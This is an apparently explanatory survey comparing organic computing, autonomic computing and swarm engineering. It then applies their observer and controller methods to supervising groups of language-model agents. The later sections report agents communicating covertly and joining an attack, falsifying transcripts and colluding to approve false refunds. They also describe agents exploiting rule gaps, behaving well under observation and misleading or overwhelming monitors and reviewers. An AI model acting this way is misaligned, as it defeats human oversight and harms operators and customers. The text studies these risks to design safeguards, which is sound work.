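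This figure understates the controller's influence, because one noise sends every bird within earshot running. But the controller never directed a bird to a particular place. It broke up dense groups and left the birds to form new arrangements, so it limited their self-organization without replacing it. It destroyed the emergent pattern, as intended, but the birds still tended to cluster and could start gathering again soon after the noise stopped. De Wolf and Holvoet's distinction between emergence and self-organization is useful here because control removed only the emergence.

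In the traffic network, whether control has destroyed the emergence depends on whether we consider a single junction or the whole street network. At a single junction, one controller chooses the plan and the lights carry it out. Schmeck classed this as weak self-organization, but the critic could fairly call it adaptive control. Schmeck classed the street network as strongly self-organized. Its green waves come from negotiations between neighbouring junctions, and people only set the objective and limits such as minimum green times.

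Adding the Regional Manager centralizes only the choice of partners. In the test designed to mislead the local method, the manager's choice of eastbound over southbound waves required only one bit of information but doubled the reduction in stops.

Researchers would disagree about how to classify the resulting network. With six junction controllers and one manager, Schmeck's ratio is 7:6, which still counts as strong self-organization. Schmeck also quoted a definition by Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, under which any explicit central control makes self-organization weak. Gero Mühl and colleagues, quoted in the same talk, require that the system have no central point of failure. The network could meet that condition, because the junctions can go back to choosing partners locally if the manager fails. Engineers will learn more by listing which component makes each decision, and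 what happens if it is switched off, than by deciding whether the network is "self-organized".

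## Choosing between organic computing, autonomic computing and swarm engineering

Asking which component makes each decision also helps a designer choose between organic computing and two related approaches, autonomic computing and swarm engineering. Autonomic computing began at IBM in 2001 as a plan for computer installations that manage themselves. In swarm engineering, which comes from robotics, designers look for local rules that make a large group of robots behave as intended, usually without a supervisor.

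### Autonomic computing

In October 2001 IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to run. Some applications had tens of millions of lines of code, and a database could have hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, had named the remedy "autonomic computing" in a speech that March, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

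Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described the design. Its basic unit consists of a managed element, such as a server or a database, and an autonomic manager that runs a loop of four steps:

1. Monitor: the manager collects measurements from the element and its surroundings.
2. Analyse: it works out whether anything needs to change.
3. Plan: it chooses actions that fit the policies people have set.
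4. Execute: it carries them out.

The steps share a store of knowledge, so researchers often call the loop MAPE-K. Kephart and Chess illustrated self-management with an accounting system that installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and a map of module dependencies to find which module caused the fault, and sends a report to a developer.

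The first two steps correspond to the observer and the last two to the controller. Managers can also supervise other managers, as in a multi-level organic system. Kephart and Chess wanted people to hand over control in stages, much like those in the organic design process.

They expected the elements to behave like independent agents. An element would provide a service only if this suited its own goals, and it would negotiate the terms. If a supplier performed badly, the element might switch to another without diagnosing the fault.

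### Swarm engineering

In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini presented swarm engineering as a new combination of swarm intelligence and dependable systems engineering. They reviewed how engineers analyse, design and test safety-critical systems, and asked how those methods might apply to swarms. Sanza Kazadi had used the term slightly earlier for a formal two-step process that, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Swarm Robotics* (2021), creates a swarm that completes a predefined task.

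Engineers want a certain behaviour from a group but can program only its individual members. Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (2012), called the usual practice "code-and-fix". A developer writes rules for one robot, watches what the group does, and changes the rules until the result looks right. This can take a long time and depends entirely on the developer's skill.

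In their alternative, the developer first formally states the property the group should have, for example that all the robots gather in one place within ten minutes in at least 95% of runs. The developer then builds a model of the swarm and refines it until a model checker, a program that systematically examines the states a model can reach, confirms that the model has the property. Simulations and trials with real robots follow.

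The real robots may still behave differently from the model. *MacroSwarm* (2024) cites a review that named the last step, turning a formal model into executable code, as one of two main shortcomings of formal methods for robot swarms. *MacroSwarm* offers ready-made blocks of collective behaviour that programmers can combine. Other designers use an evolutionary algorithm or reinforcement learning to find the rules. Swarm engineers use machine learning too, but mostly before the robots go into service.

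### One task, three designs

Suppose a landowner wants early warning of fires in a dry field. The field has 36 plots, and the landowner has 40 robots with smoke detectors. Each robot covers the plot it is standing in, and every plot should have a robot.

A swarm engineer would look for a local rule. If the 40 robots wandered at random, about 12 of the 36 plots would be empty at any moment, since 36 × (35/36)⁴⁰ = 11.7. Under a better rule, when several robots meet in a plot, the one with the lowest serial number stays and each of the others moves to a random neighbouring plot.

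With this rule, a covered plot stays covered as long as its robots work, because one of them always stays. If any plot is empty, the 40 robots occupy at most 35 plots, so at least five are surplus. These keep moving until one reaches an empty plot. The robots therefore eventually cover the whole field, and they can do so again after any four have broken down. They need no map and no contact with a control centre, so this design works best where communication is poor and the task rarely changes.

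But the proof assumes that a robot in a plot can detect smoke. If a robot's detector fails while its radio and wheels still work, the others will keep leaving the plot to it, and nothing in the system monitors the field as a whole. The proof also puts no limit on how long a gap can last, so the engineer has to find that out from simulations and trials.

In an autonomic design, each robot tests its detector regularly and reports the result, its position and its battery charge to a manager. When a detector fails, the manager sends the nearest spare robot straight to the plot. An autonomic design works best when the elements report their condition accurately and the owner has the right to change them, as in a company's own data centre.

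A badly written policy can do a lot of damage here. If the landowner tells the manager to keep as many detectors as possible in working order, the manager can best meet that goal by leaving all 40 robots in the shed. Kephart and Chess warned that autonomic systems would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of mistakes in specifying goals, and that these mistakes would be hard to trace. They wanted the systems to check for goals that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible to achieve. The landowner's policy might well pass, because it is consistent and easy to achieve, and it sounds sensible.

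An organic design could keep the swarm rule and add an observer and controller that adjust how long surplus robots wait before moving on. When every plot is covered, four robots are surplus. Short waits let them fill gaps quickly but drain their batteries. The best waiting time depends on how often robots break down, which changes with the weather, so the controller learns it during operation and tests new values in a simulation before using them. If the controller fails, the robots still cover the field with their last setting. The extra effort is worthwhile when conditions keep changing and the designer has a reasonable simulator.

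The weak point is the observer's summary. If it includes the number of stuck robots but not their locations, the controller will choose the same waiting time whether they are scattered over the field or all in one muddy corner far from the spares. The controller of the simulated chickens had the same problem because its observer did not measure the birds' energy.

| | Autonomic computing | Organic computing | Swarm engineering |
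|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Servers, databases, networks | Traffic lights, factory cells, power plants | Many similar robots |
| Where control sits | A manager for each element, often with higher managers above | A layer above parts that can also run without it | The robots' own rules |
| Source of global behaviour | Policies, and agreements between elements | Local interactions that a controller adjusts | Local interactions that engineers design in advance |
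| Learning in operation | Possible | Usual | Uncommon |
| Main assurance | Tests on the live system and a way back to the old version | Runtime checks against fixed limits | Proofs about a model, then simulations and trials |
| Characteristic failure | Efficient pursuit of a wrong policy | A summary that omits something important | Robots that break the model's assumptions |

A designer can combine the three approaches. The organic version of the fire watch already contains the swarm rule, and adding the detector tests from the autonomic version would let it find robots that cannot detect smoke.

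### Which differences are real

The most important difference is whether anything monitors and corrects the whole system while it runs. Autonomic and organic systems have supervisors for this, so people can change the goals at runtime. In a pure swarm, changing the goal usually requires changing the rules. For example, if the landowner wants two robots in the driest plots, the engineer has to revise the rule and repeat the proof.

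Systems also differ in how easily they can undo a mistake. Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested that a new element might instead run alongside a trusted one that does a similar job. This is reasonable for accounting software, which can return to its old version within minutes, but a collision between two robots cannot be undone. Physical systems therefore depend more on limits that act before a mistake happens, such as the result checker in the factory cell.

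The other differences between autonomic and organic computing are less clear. According to Richter, autonomic computing was for maintaining servers with as little human involvement as possible, whereas organic computing was for technical systems that interact with people. Richter also wrote that autonomic computing did not emphasize learning at every level or address controlled self-organization.

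Richter was right about the applications. IBM, for example, used its architecture in the DB2 database. The claim about self-organization is harder to accept, because Kephart and Chess described understanding, controlling and designing emergent behaviour as a challenge "at the heart of autonomic computing". They also discussed what happens when many learning elements adapt to one another. Such elements are not guaranteed to stabilize, and researchers had already observed instability among competing price-setting programs. The two fields therefore had much the same ambitions, though organic computing researchers put more work into two-level learning and measures of emergence.

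Kephart and Chess also posed the central problem of swarm engineering, which is to derive local rules from a desired global behaviour. They cited Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, who had used genetic algorithms to evolve such rules for simple cellular automata, grids of cells such as the Game of Life.

Mechanical engineers developed another layered design, the operator/controller module. Its lowest level controls the machine directly, a middle level switches between control programs, and a top level plans and learns. The lower two levels must meet strict deadlines, while the top one has more time. Richter thought this design did not learn from the live system's feedback, but a designer of fast machinery may care more about its explicit treatment of deadlines.

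Separate funding helped keep the three names distinct. IBM promoted autonomic computing, and the DFG funded organic computing. The European Union funded E-SWARM, which contributed to an engineering methodology for artificial swarms, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Tomforde and colleagues also mention closely related programmes in Europe and Australia. In 2002 the consultancy Forrester Research added to the confusion over names by recommending "Organic IT" as a strategy for companies' information systems.

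Some swarm researchers are now moving towards supervision. In *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert (2026) argued against treating swarms only as large groups of simple, identical robots that sense and communicate locally. Hauert wants specialized robots that also share information globally, and wants people to be able to monitor and control the swarm's collective behaviour. Such a swarm would need something very like the observer used in organic computing.

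### What became of autonomic computing and swarm engineering

Kephart and Chess predicted that people would eventually take self-managing systems for granted, and this has partly happened. Cloud platforms routinely restart failed programs, add servers when demand rises and withdraw faulty updates, although few operators call this autonomic computing. The harder parts of the vision, such as elements that negotiate with previously unknown elements and diagnose unfamiliar faults, are much less common.

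As a research field, autonomic computing has merged with the study of self-adaptive and self-organizing systems. In 2017 each still had its own conference, the latter run by the IEEE. The two conferences have since become one, which scheduled its seventh meeting for September 2026 in Cesena, Italy. The call for ACSOS (2026) invited workshops on both subjects and suggested autonomous swarms as one possible application.

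Swarm engineering is still a separate discipline, and Hauert holds a professorship in it at the University of Bristol. Hauert thinks that, after two decades of progress, swarm robotics is "approaching the point" of offering ready-made solutions for real environments. This is an optimistic forecast from a leading practitioner, but it also implies that customers cannot yet buy a ready-made swarm for such environments.

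### Organic computing after 2011

When the DFG's priority programme ended in 2011, Müller-Schloer, Schmeck and Theo Ungerer published its results in the book *Organic Computing – A Paradigm Shift for Complex Systems*. Researchers from Germany and Switzerland met in Hünfeld in 2013 and 2014 to discuss what to do next. In 2017 Müller-Schloer and Tomforde published a textbook, *Organic Computing – Technical Systems for Survival in the Real World*.

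Regular meetings kept the community together. Besides the workshops on system integration, Tomforde and colleagues describe a yearly workshop on self-optimization in "autonomic and organic" systems. That workshop and a colloquium for doctoral students both reached their fifth editions in 2017. The GI Special Interest Group Organic Computing's *Call for Papers and Participation* announced the thirteenth colloquium for April 2025 in Kiel, and the fourteenth followed in Erlangen in June 2026.

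The GI Special Interest Group Organic Computing invited students of autonomic computing, self-aware systems, autonomous learning and trustworthy systems to the 2026 colloquium, as well as those working on organic computing itself. The programme of OC-DDC (2026) had eight doctoral talks. Some were close to the field's original concerns, such as self-organizing production cells and controlled adaptation at runtime. Others covered a robotic guide dog, a swarm of farm robots and a model of spray drying. In the *Submission Guidelines* for the 2025 meeting, the organizers told students to explain how their projects related to organic computing, which suggests that the connection is not always obvious. They recommended the 2017 textbook or the article by Tomforde's group as a basis for the explanation.

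Researchers in the field seem aware that it risks losing its identity. When the GI Special Interest Group Organic Computing (2026) met in Mainz in March, its agenda included a discussion on strengthening organic computing in the context of machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. The meeting was part of ARCS (2026), a computer architecture conference with its own organic computing sessions. The five talks in the first session give an idea of current research.

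According to the abstract of *ORCA-Next*, which Marco Hüller presented, the observer/controller architecture often remains purely conceptual in practice. Because it does not specify exactly how the parts should run, research groups implement it inconsistently, and engineers find the results hard to compare or audit. *ORCA-Next* divides the work among modules for observation, decision, security and evolution, and a fixed core controls the order in which they run and exchange messages. This proposal came twenty years after the generic architecture appeared, which suggests that the field's best-known idea has served more as a way of thinking than as reusable software. The abstract mentions an illustrative example but no test on a working installation.

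Another talk described observers that evolve to find repeating patterns without being told what to look for. They must both detect a rhythm and predict the system's next states, which guards against patterns that exist only by chance. In tests on cellular automata, they found well-known oscillating patterns in the Game of Life and worked under other rules too. This could make observers less dependent on attributes a designer chose in advance, but so far it covers only periodic patterns in simple simulations.

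A vision paper in the same session proposed an "awareness engine" that organizes information for agents and builds on IBM's MAPE-K loop, which shows that the boundary between organic and autonomic computing now matters little. According to a fourth talk, most practical research on trust considers only reliability and correctness, neglecting other facets of trust.

Industrial use is hard to find. Organic traffic control has no known deployment, and the power plant and factory studies were mainly simulations. Cars are one possible route into industry. According to the fifth talk at ARCS, future cars could use methods such as artificial DNA, in which every processor stores a compact plan of the whole system so that the remaining processors can rebuild its functions if one fails. Safety-critical car components need certification, so as a first step the researchers checked the method's basic building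 blocks with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing constraints. They found rare cases in which some blocks could behave wrongly and made initial improvements, but UPPAAL could not express everything needed to certify all the blocks.

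## Applying the methods to populations of AI agents

Many companies now run groups of language-model agents. Each agent uses a large language model to decide what to do next, operate tools such as a database or an email account, and exchange messages with people and other agents. These groups can do things their operators neither planned nor noticed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

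Less dramatic failures are easier to produce. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a two-week live trial in which researchers documented eleven. Agents got stuck in loops for up to nine days, disclosed 124 email records to an unauthorized person, and corrupted one another through shared channels.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two of them refund the same order. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between an agent and the agent that is supposed to check its work. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use.

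### Conventions and coordination in groups of agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents develop shared conventions by themselves. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of the same model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. The agents had a record of only their last five games, and their instructions did not mention that they belonged to a group.

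With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agreement is emergent in the sense used in organic computing, because nobody programmed a common letter into any agent.

The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. In 10,000 trials without any memory of earlier games, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose the letter M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game, the figure was 56.3%. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Small differences like this made the group more likely to settle on M, a bias that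 testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. There is therefore no general number of compromised agents that a company can safely tolerate.

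Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The task is hard because the agents have to react differently from one another to succeed. If the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 40, the total is 100 too high. If each then lowers its guess by 20, the total is 100 too low.

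Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl then tested whether the agents' guesses together contained information about the group's future that they did not contain separately. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* points out that researchers often describe a group of agents as greater than the sum of its parts without such a test.

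The pooled results showed emergence under all three prompts, but only the last prompt produced stable coordination towards the target. This is good evidence that a small change in every agent's instructions can alter how a group behaves, although the groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. An observer could not rely on the main test when watching a single group, because it was significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than expected by chance.

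Both studies used simple games and tested models released between 2023 and 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Their results show what can happen in a group of agents, but the exact percentages probably do not apply to current models.

### Has anyone connected the two fields?

No known published work applies organic computing to groups of language-model agents. The agents in Frost and Nieße's energy system have an observer and a controller, but these agents optimize power use and do not contain language models.

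The closest match is *LAMAS*, a 2026 architecture by Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues that places IBM's monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop over a group of language-model agents. They argue that researchers on multi-agent systems solved many of the relevant problems between 1990 and 2010, and that developers should reuse those solutions. In their design, "position agents" enforce the rules of an organization, and language-model agents fill the positions. They write of a "corridor" of permissible actions, an image the Augsburg group also used for its invariants. They cite Kephart and Chess on autonomic computing but no work on organic computing, and they present no experiments.

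Other researchers combine language models with related ideas. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of using these models inside the supervising loop, and *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues) also considers agents that handle the adaptation themselves. *Multi-agent systems powered by large language models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025) replaces the fixed programs of simulated ants and birds with prompts. *Waggle* (2026) is closer to swarm engineering. It trains a single local rule that every agent follows, and the group's organization forms as the agents apply it repeatedly.

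The idea that organic computing's methods apply to such agents is therefore an inference, even where researchers on AI agents have independently proposed similar methods. To test it, suppose an online retailer runs 100 agents that answer customers' questions and issue refunds, using an order database, a refund system, email and web search.

### Drawing the boundary

The retailer has to decide what belongs to the system under observation and control. The system must include the 100 agents and anything that one agent can write to and another can read, because agents can influence one another through it. Examples are shared files, notes in the order database and the retailer's own website. A single file shared by all the agents connects all 4,950 pairs of them.

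*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox whose designers define, monitor and control every channel in and out. Complete isolation would be safer, but a retailer, for example, would have little use for agents that cannot affect the outside world. The paper also proposes that every agent, including any created by other agents, have an unforgeable identity linked to a legally responsible owner. Each agent would register a role, such as "data analyst", which determines the tools and data it may use.

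The analogy with organic computing is weaker here because agents may be able to change what the system contains. The robots in a factory cell cannot build another robot or install a new radio, so the engineer's list of parts and connections stays correct until something breaks. An agent that can write and run programs may be able to start more agents or find a channel that nobody listed. The retailer should therefore treat its system boundary as an assumption and keep checking it, for instance by looking for activity it cannot trace to a registered agent.

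Customers may also send their own shopping agents. These are outside the boundary because the retailer cannot inspect or reprogram them, so it would have to infer their influence from its own records. They resemble the navigation company whose recommendations affected the city's traffic lights.

### Choosing what to observe

The retailer has a large advantage over most organic computing projects because it can record every message, every use of a tool and often the text in which an agent reasons about its next step. Richter's observer, by contrast, had no data on the chickens' energy. The retailer's observer can also read the contents of messages, which Frost and Nieße's observers needed to detect falsified data.

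A simple indicator to begin with is how the agents are distributed over the four tools. If 25 agents are using each tool, the entropy H is at its maximum of 2 bits and the relative emergence e is 0. If 85 are using the order database and five are using each of the others,

H = 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.85 bits

and e = (2 − 0.85)/2, or about 0.58. An observer with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm.

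| Situation | Agents per tool (database, refunds, email, search) | H | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Delivery strike | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Agents jointly approve false refunds | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The alarm may be false. During a delivery strike, most customers ask where their parcels are, so the agents look up the orders. The agents are all responding to the same outside event without having coordinated. An outage of the other tools would have a similar effect.

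The last row of the table is more worrying, because the indicator stays at 0 even if the 25 agents using the refund system have agreed to approve one another's false refunds. It measures only how many agents use a tool, not what they do with it. It would also miss agents that take turns, or that agree by email to hide their mistakes.

Comparing the distribution with that of a normal day would remove some false alarms. If 85 agents usually use the database, the strike pattern has a divergence of 0 and an even spread has a divergence of 1.3 bits. But the false refunds would still go unnoticed if the agents kept to the usual distribution.

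The observer could instead look for relationships between agents. Suppose two agents use all four tools equally often, but the tool that one uses always determines which tool the other uses a minute later. The mutual information between their choices is then 2 bits, although each agent's pattern looks random. But 100 agents form 9,900 pairs of a leading and a following agent, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 99 pairs even if no agents were coordinating. Many of the real relationships would also be legitimate, since one agent may look up an order and pass the case to another for a refund.

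The contents of the messages are more informative but harder to summarize. A radio device in an organic network sends a few types of message with fixed meanings. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes agents that coordinate mainly through ordinary language, and that form intentions and plan for themselves. Two such agents can agree on almost anything in a sentence, perhaps in wording that looks innocent. A measure based on the size, timing and recipients of messages would not distinguish that agreement from a harmless message.

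The retailer could use another language model to read the messages, which is probably the only practical way to check thousands of them a day. But this observer can make the same mistakes as the agents, and a message could contain text designed to mislead it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* calls this the recursive problem of "governing the governor". The flock does not pose this problem, because chickens cannot deliberately mislead the camera that monitors them.

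Agents may also change their behaviour or their records because they know they are being watched. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The retailer should therefore compare what the agents report with records they cannot alter, such as the bank's list of payments. Tomašev and colleagues recommend logs that only accept new entries and use cryptography to reveal later changes. An entry could still be false when it is written. They also advise withholding details of the monitoring from the agents so that they cannot plan around it.

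Tomašev and colleagues would also have the observer track what the group can do. If a group regularly solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, or a few agents form a stable and very busy network, the company may be running a more capable system than it approved.

### Setting limits

The factory cell's result checker is probably the method that carries over best. The retailer can write conditions that every refund must meet, and an ordinary program can test them before any money moves:

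- The refund belongs to a real order.
- The total refunded for an order is no more than the customer paid.
- The agent that requests a refund is not the agent that approves it.

As in the factory, it does not matter how an agent arrived at its proposal. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes similar "behavioral contracts" that combine conditions, invariants and recovery steps and apply them while an agent runs.

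Many important requirements cannot take this form. For example, there is no formula that a program could use to check "treat customers fairly" in a fraction of a second. *Always-On Agents* cites a rule that reserves automatic checks for things that are observable, clear-cut and urgent. Companies would handle the rest through the system's design, written policy, later audits or referral to a person.

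Limiting each agent separately can also leave the group only weakly limited. Suppose a retailer has 100 agents, and each may refund up to €50 without approval. If they all pay the same customer €50 for "inconvenience", the retailer loses €5,000 even though no agent has exceeded its limit. A cap on total refunds per customer would prevent this. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues more generally that contracts with individual agents become structurally insufficient for some groups of people and agents.

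The biggest difference from the factory is that agents may search for gaps in the rules. In a production cell, such a gap could cause harm only by accident. An agent with a strong incentive to close cases quickly could discover that nobody checks refunds on cancelled orders, exploit the gap every time and tell other agents about it. An incomplete set of rules is therefore more dangerous with agents, and the retailer would need to keep revising it.

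A checker that tests agents' laws also cannot make the agents choose well. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. The agents propose laws written as short programs, and a checker tests each law before the vote and returns faulty ones for revision. Self-government helped the group survive when fish were plentiful, but not when there were too few to keep all five agents alive. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws that removed members, but voted them down.

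*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) adds a supervisor. Every ten time steps, a language model receives a short description of the population and proposes a policy for influencing it. A governing layer discards proposals that violate fixed limits, scores the rest and logs every rejection. This closely resembles an observer followed by a search and a result checker. It also has the same weakness, because the description consists largely of averages and could hide problems in a small group.

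Researchers disagree about how much freedom to leave agents within the limits. Dellen and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents mostly failed to organize themselves. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents that acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles did 14% better than agents under central control and 44% better than fully autonomous ones. These positions are compatible if some structure helps but prescribing everything does not, which is also the idea behind controlled self-organization. The best amount of structure probably depends on the task and the model.

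### Intervening

The retailer can change its agents' instructions, the connections between them or their surroundings. Changing instructions is easier than it was in most organic systems, since one sentence added to a prompt can reach all 100 agents within seconds. The effect is less predictable, though. A radio will wait two seconds if a controller sets its waiting time to two seconds, but an agent may misunderstand an instruction, give it little weight or follow it in a way nobody intended.

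Changes to tools and connections are more reliable because they do not depend on the agents' cooperation. If the retailer removes an agent's access to the refund system, the agent cannot issue refunds through it, whatever its goals are. Frost and Nieße found that when either a central or a local controller excluded a compromised agent, their energy system's solutions returned to the normal range. Under local control, the number of messages sometimes rose above its normal range because each agent had to warn its neighbours. Among language-model agents, such warnings would create another risk, since a compromised agent could accuse an honest one.

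Replacing a faulty agent may not help either. One drill can break while the others keep working, but the retailer's agents may all be copies of one model with the same weakness. Suppose three agents check each refund and each misses 10% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one false refund in 1,000, but if they all miss the same ones, that rises to one in ten. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of using many similar agents.

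Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the agents' surroundings through automatic "circuit breakers" with several levels. The mildest would make interactions more expensive or slow down particular agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. This fits organic computing's principle of intervening as little as necessary. However, agents that pursue a goal strategically may switch to an unrestricted channel, so the observer has to check what they do next.

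Some evidence from individual agents suggests that simple interventions can work. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) tested a supervisor that uses rules such as telling an agent to change direction after twelve exploratory steps in a row. The task success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, and the amount of text the models processed fell by 44%. Tasks in which a rule applied succeeded more often than the others (96.4% compared with 86.8%), but this does not show that the rules caused the difference, because the tasks without an intervention were mostly short and their failures came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply.

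The developers also had a rule that triggered once a task reached twelve steps, because it had seemed sensible to treat a long task as a failing one. They disabled it after finding in their records that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. The retailer should expect some of its own first limits to be wrong too.

Timing matters as much as it did for the robots that needed 30 seconds to spread out. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a company that corrects its agents' actions within seconds, their skills within days and its policies within weeks. It warns that these linked feedback loops can oscillate, or turn a response to a temporary problem into a permanent policy. After a week-long delivery strike, for instance, the retailer might adopt a generous refund policy that made sense only during the strike.

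### Running trials before release

Prothmann could test signal plans in advance because traffic engineers already had programs that simulated cars reasonably well. Nobody has a comparable simulator for 100 language-model agents exchanging thousands of messages with one another and with customers.

The retailer can instead run copies of the real agents in a sandbox. The copies represent the agents more accurately than any simplified model, but their surroundings are still simulated. Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, and the sandbox will contain only the attacks its designers have thought of. Agents may also recognize the test and behave better than they would in service. Traffic engineers did not have this problem, because simulated cars cannot tell that they are being tested. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such tests match real use.

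Dellen and colleagues propose a simulator that runs alongside the live system and predicts the effects of a reorganization. It represents each agent with a statistical model based on the agent's past behaviour, including a number for how readily the agent follows the organization's rules. The simulator could be accurate enough to predict whether moving ten agents from email to refunds will shorten the queue, but it could not predict a strategy that the agents have never used.

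Passing a limited number of trials is also weak evidence that failures are rare. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each of the retailer's agents handles 50 cases a day, a 1% rate would mean 50 failures a day across all of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the conditions it tested.

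Trials with a few agents may not predict how a hundred will behave. In 7,150 preliminary experiments with groups of three to 15 agents, Riedl found that each additional member cut the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are little more than a third of those for a group of three. The choice of model also matters. In the experiment with letters, results ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model. The retailer should therefore repeat its trials at full size whenever it adopts a new model, even if that model is better at every individual task.

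*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk sectors may require agents to pass tests in a completely sealed sandbox first, while low-risk sectors may not. After any such tests, the retailer could follow the stages of the organic design process. The agents would at first only propose refunds for a person to approve, then issue small ones themselves while the retailer checks the logs. Unlike a sandbox, each stage tests the agents on real customers. But an agent that behaves well to gain more freedom would pass every stage, just as the cunning agents built up a good reputation before they cheated.

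### Escalating to people

Some decisions have to go to a person, and the retailer needs to plan for how many. With 5,000 cases a day, referring 2% means 100 decisions, a full day's work for one person at five minutes each. Referring 20% would take more than ten people, and they might start approving cases without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that human checks may become impractical at high volumes, and that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

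It would help to refer patterns to people instead of individual cases. If 100 agents suddenly issue refunds to the same account, one person can investigate the refunds as one incident. Tomašev and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that halts the agents and automatically reports the anomaly for analysis. The system would return to full operation only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained.

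Stopping the agents is harder than switching off a machine, because an agent may have delegated parts of its task to others that continue after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to keep track of all delegated work and to have a safe way to resume if the interruption turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, the retailer might stop an agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has issued the refund.

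The retailer also has to decide what happens when the observer fails or nobody answers a referral. Organic systems normally carry on without their supervisor. That would be a poor rule for agents that can spend money, because their unsupervised behaviour may be what worries the retailer. Instead, the agents could lose access to the refund system and only answer questions.

When a person does investigate, the agents can explain their actions in ordinary language, which most organic controllers could not do. Their explanations are not necessarily true, however. An agent that has issued a false refund may give a convincing reason for it, so the investigator should look at the order, the payment and the messages that preceded the refund before asking the agent.
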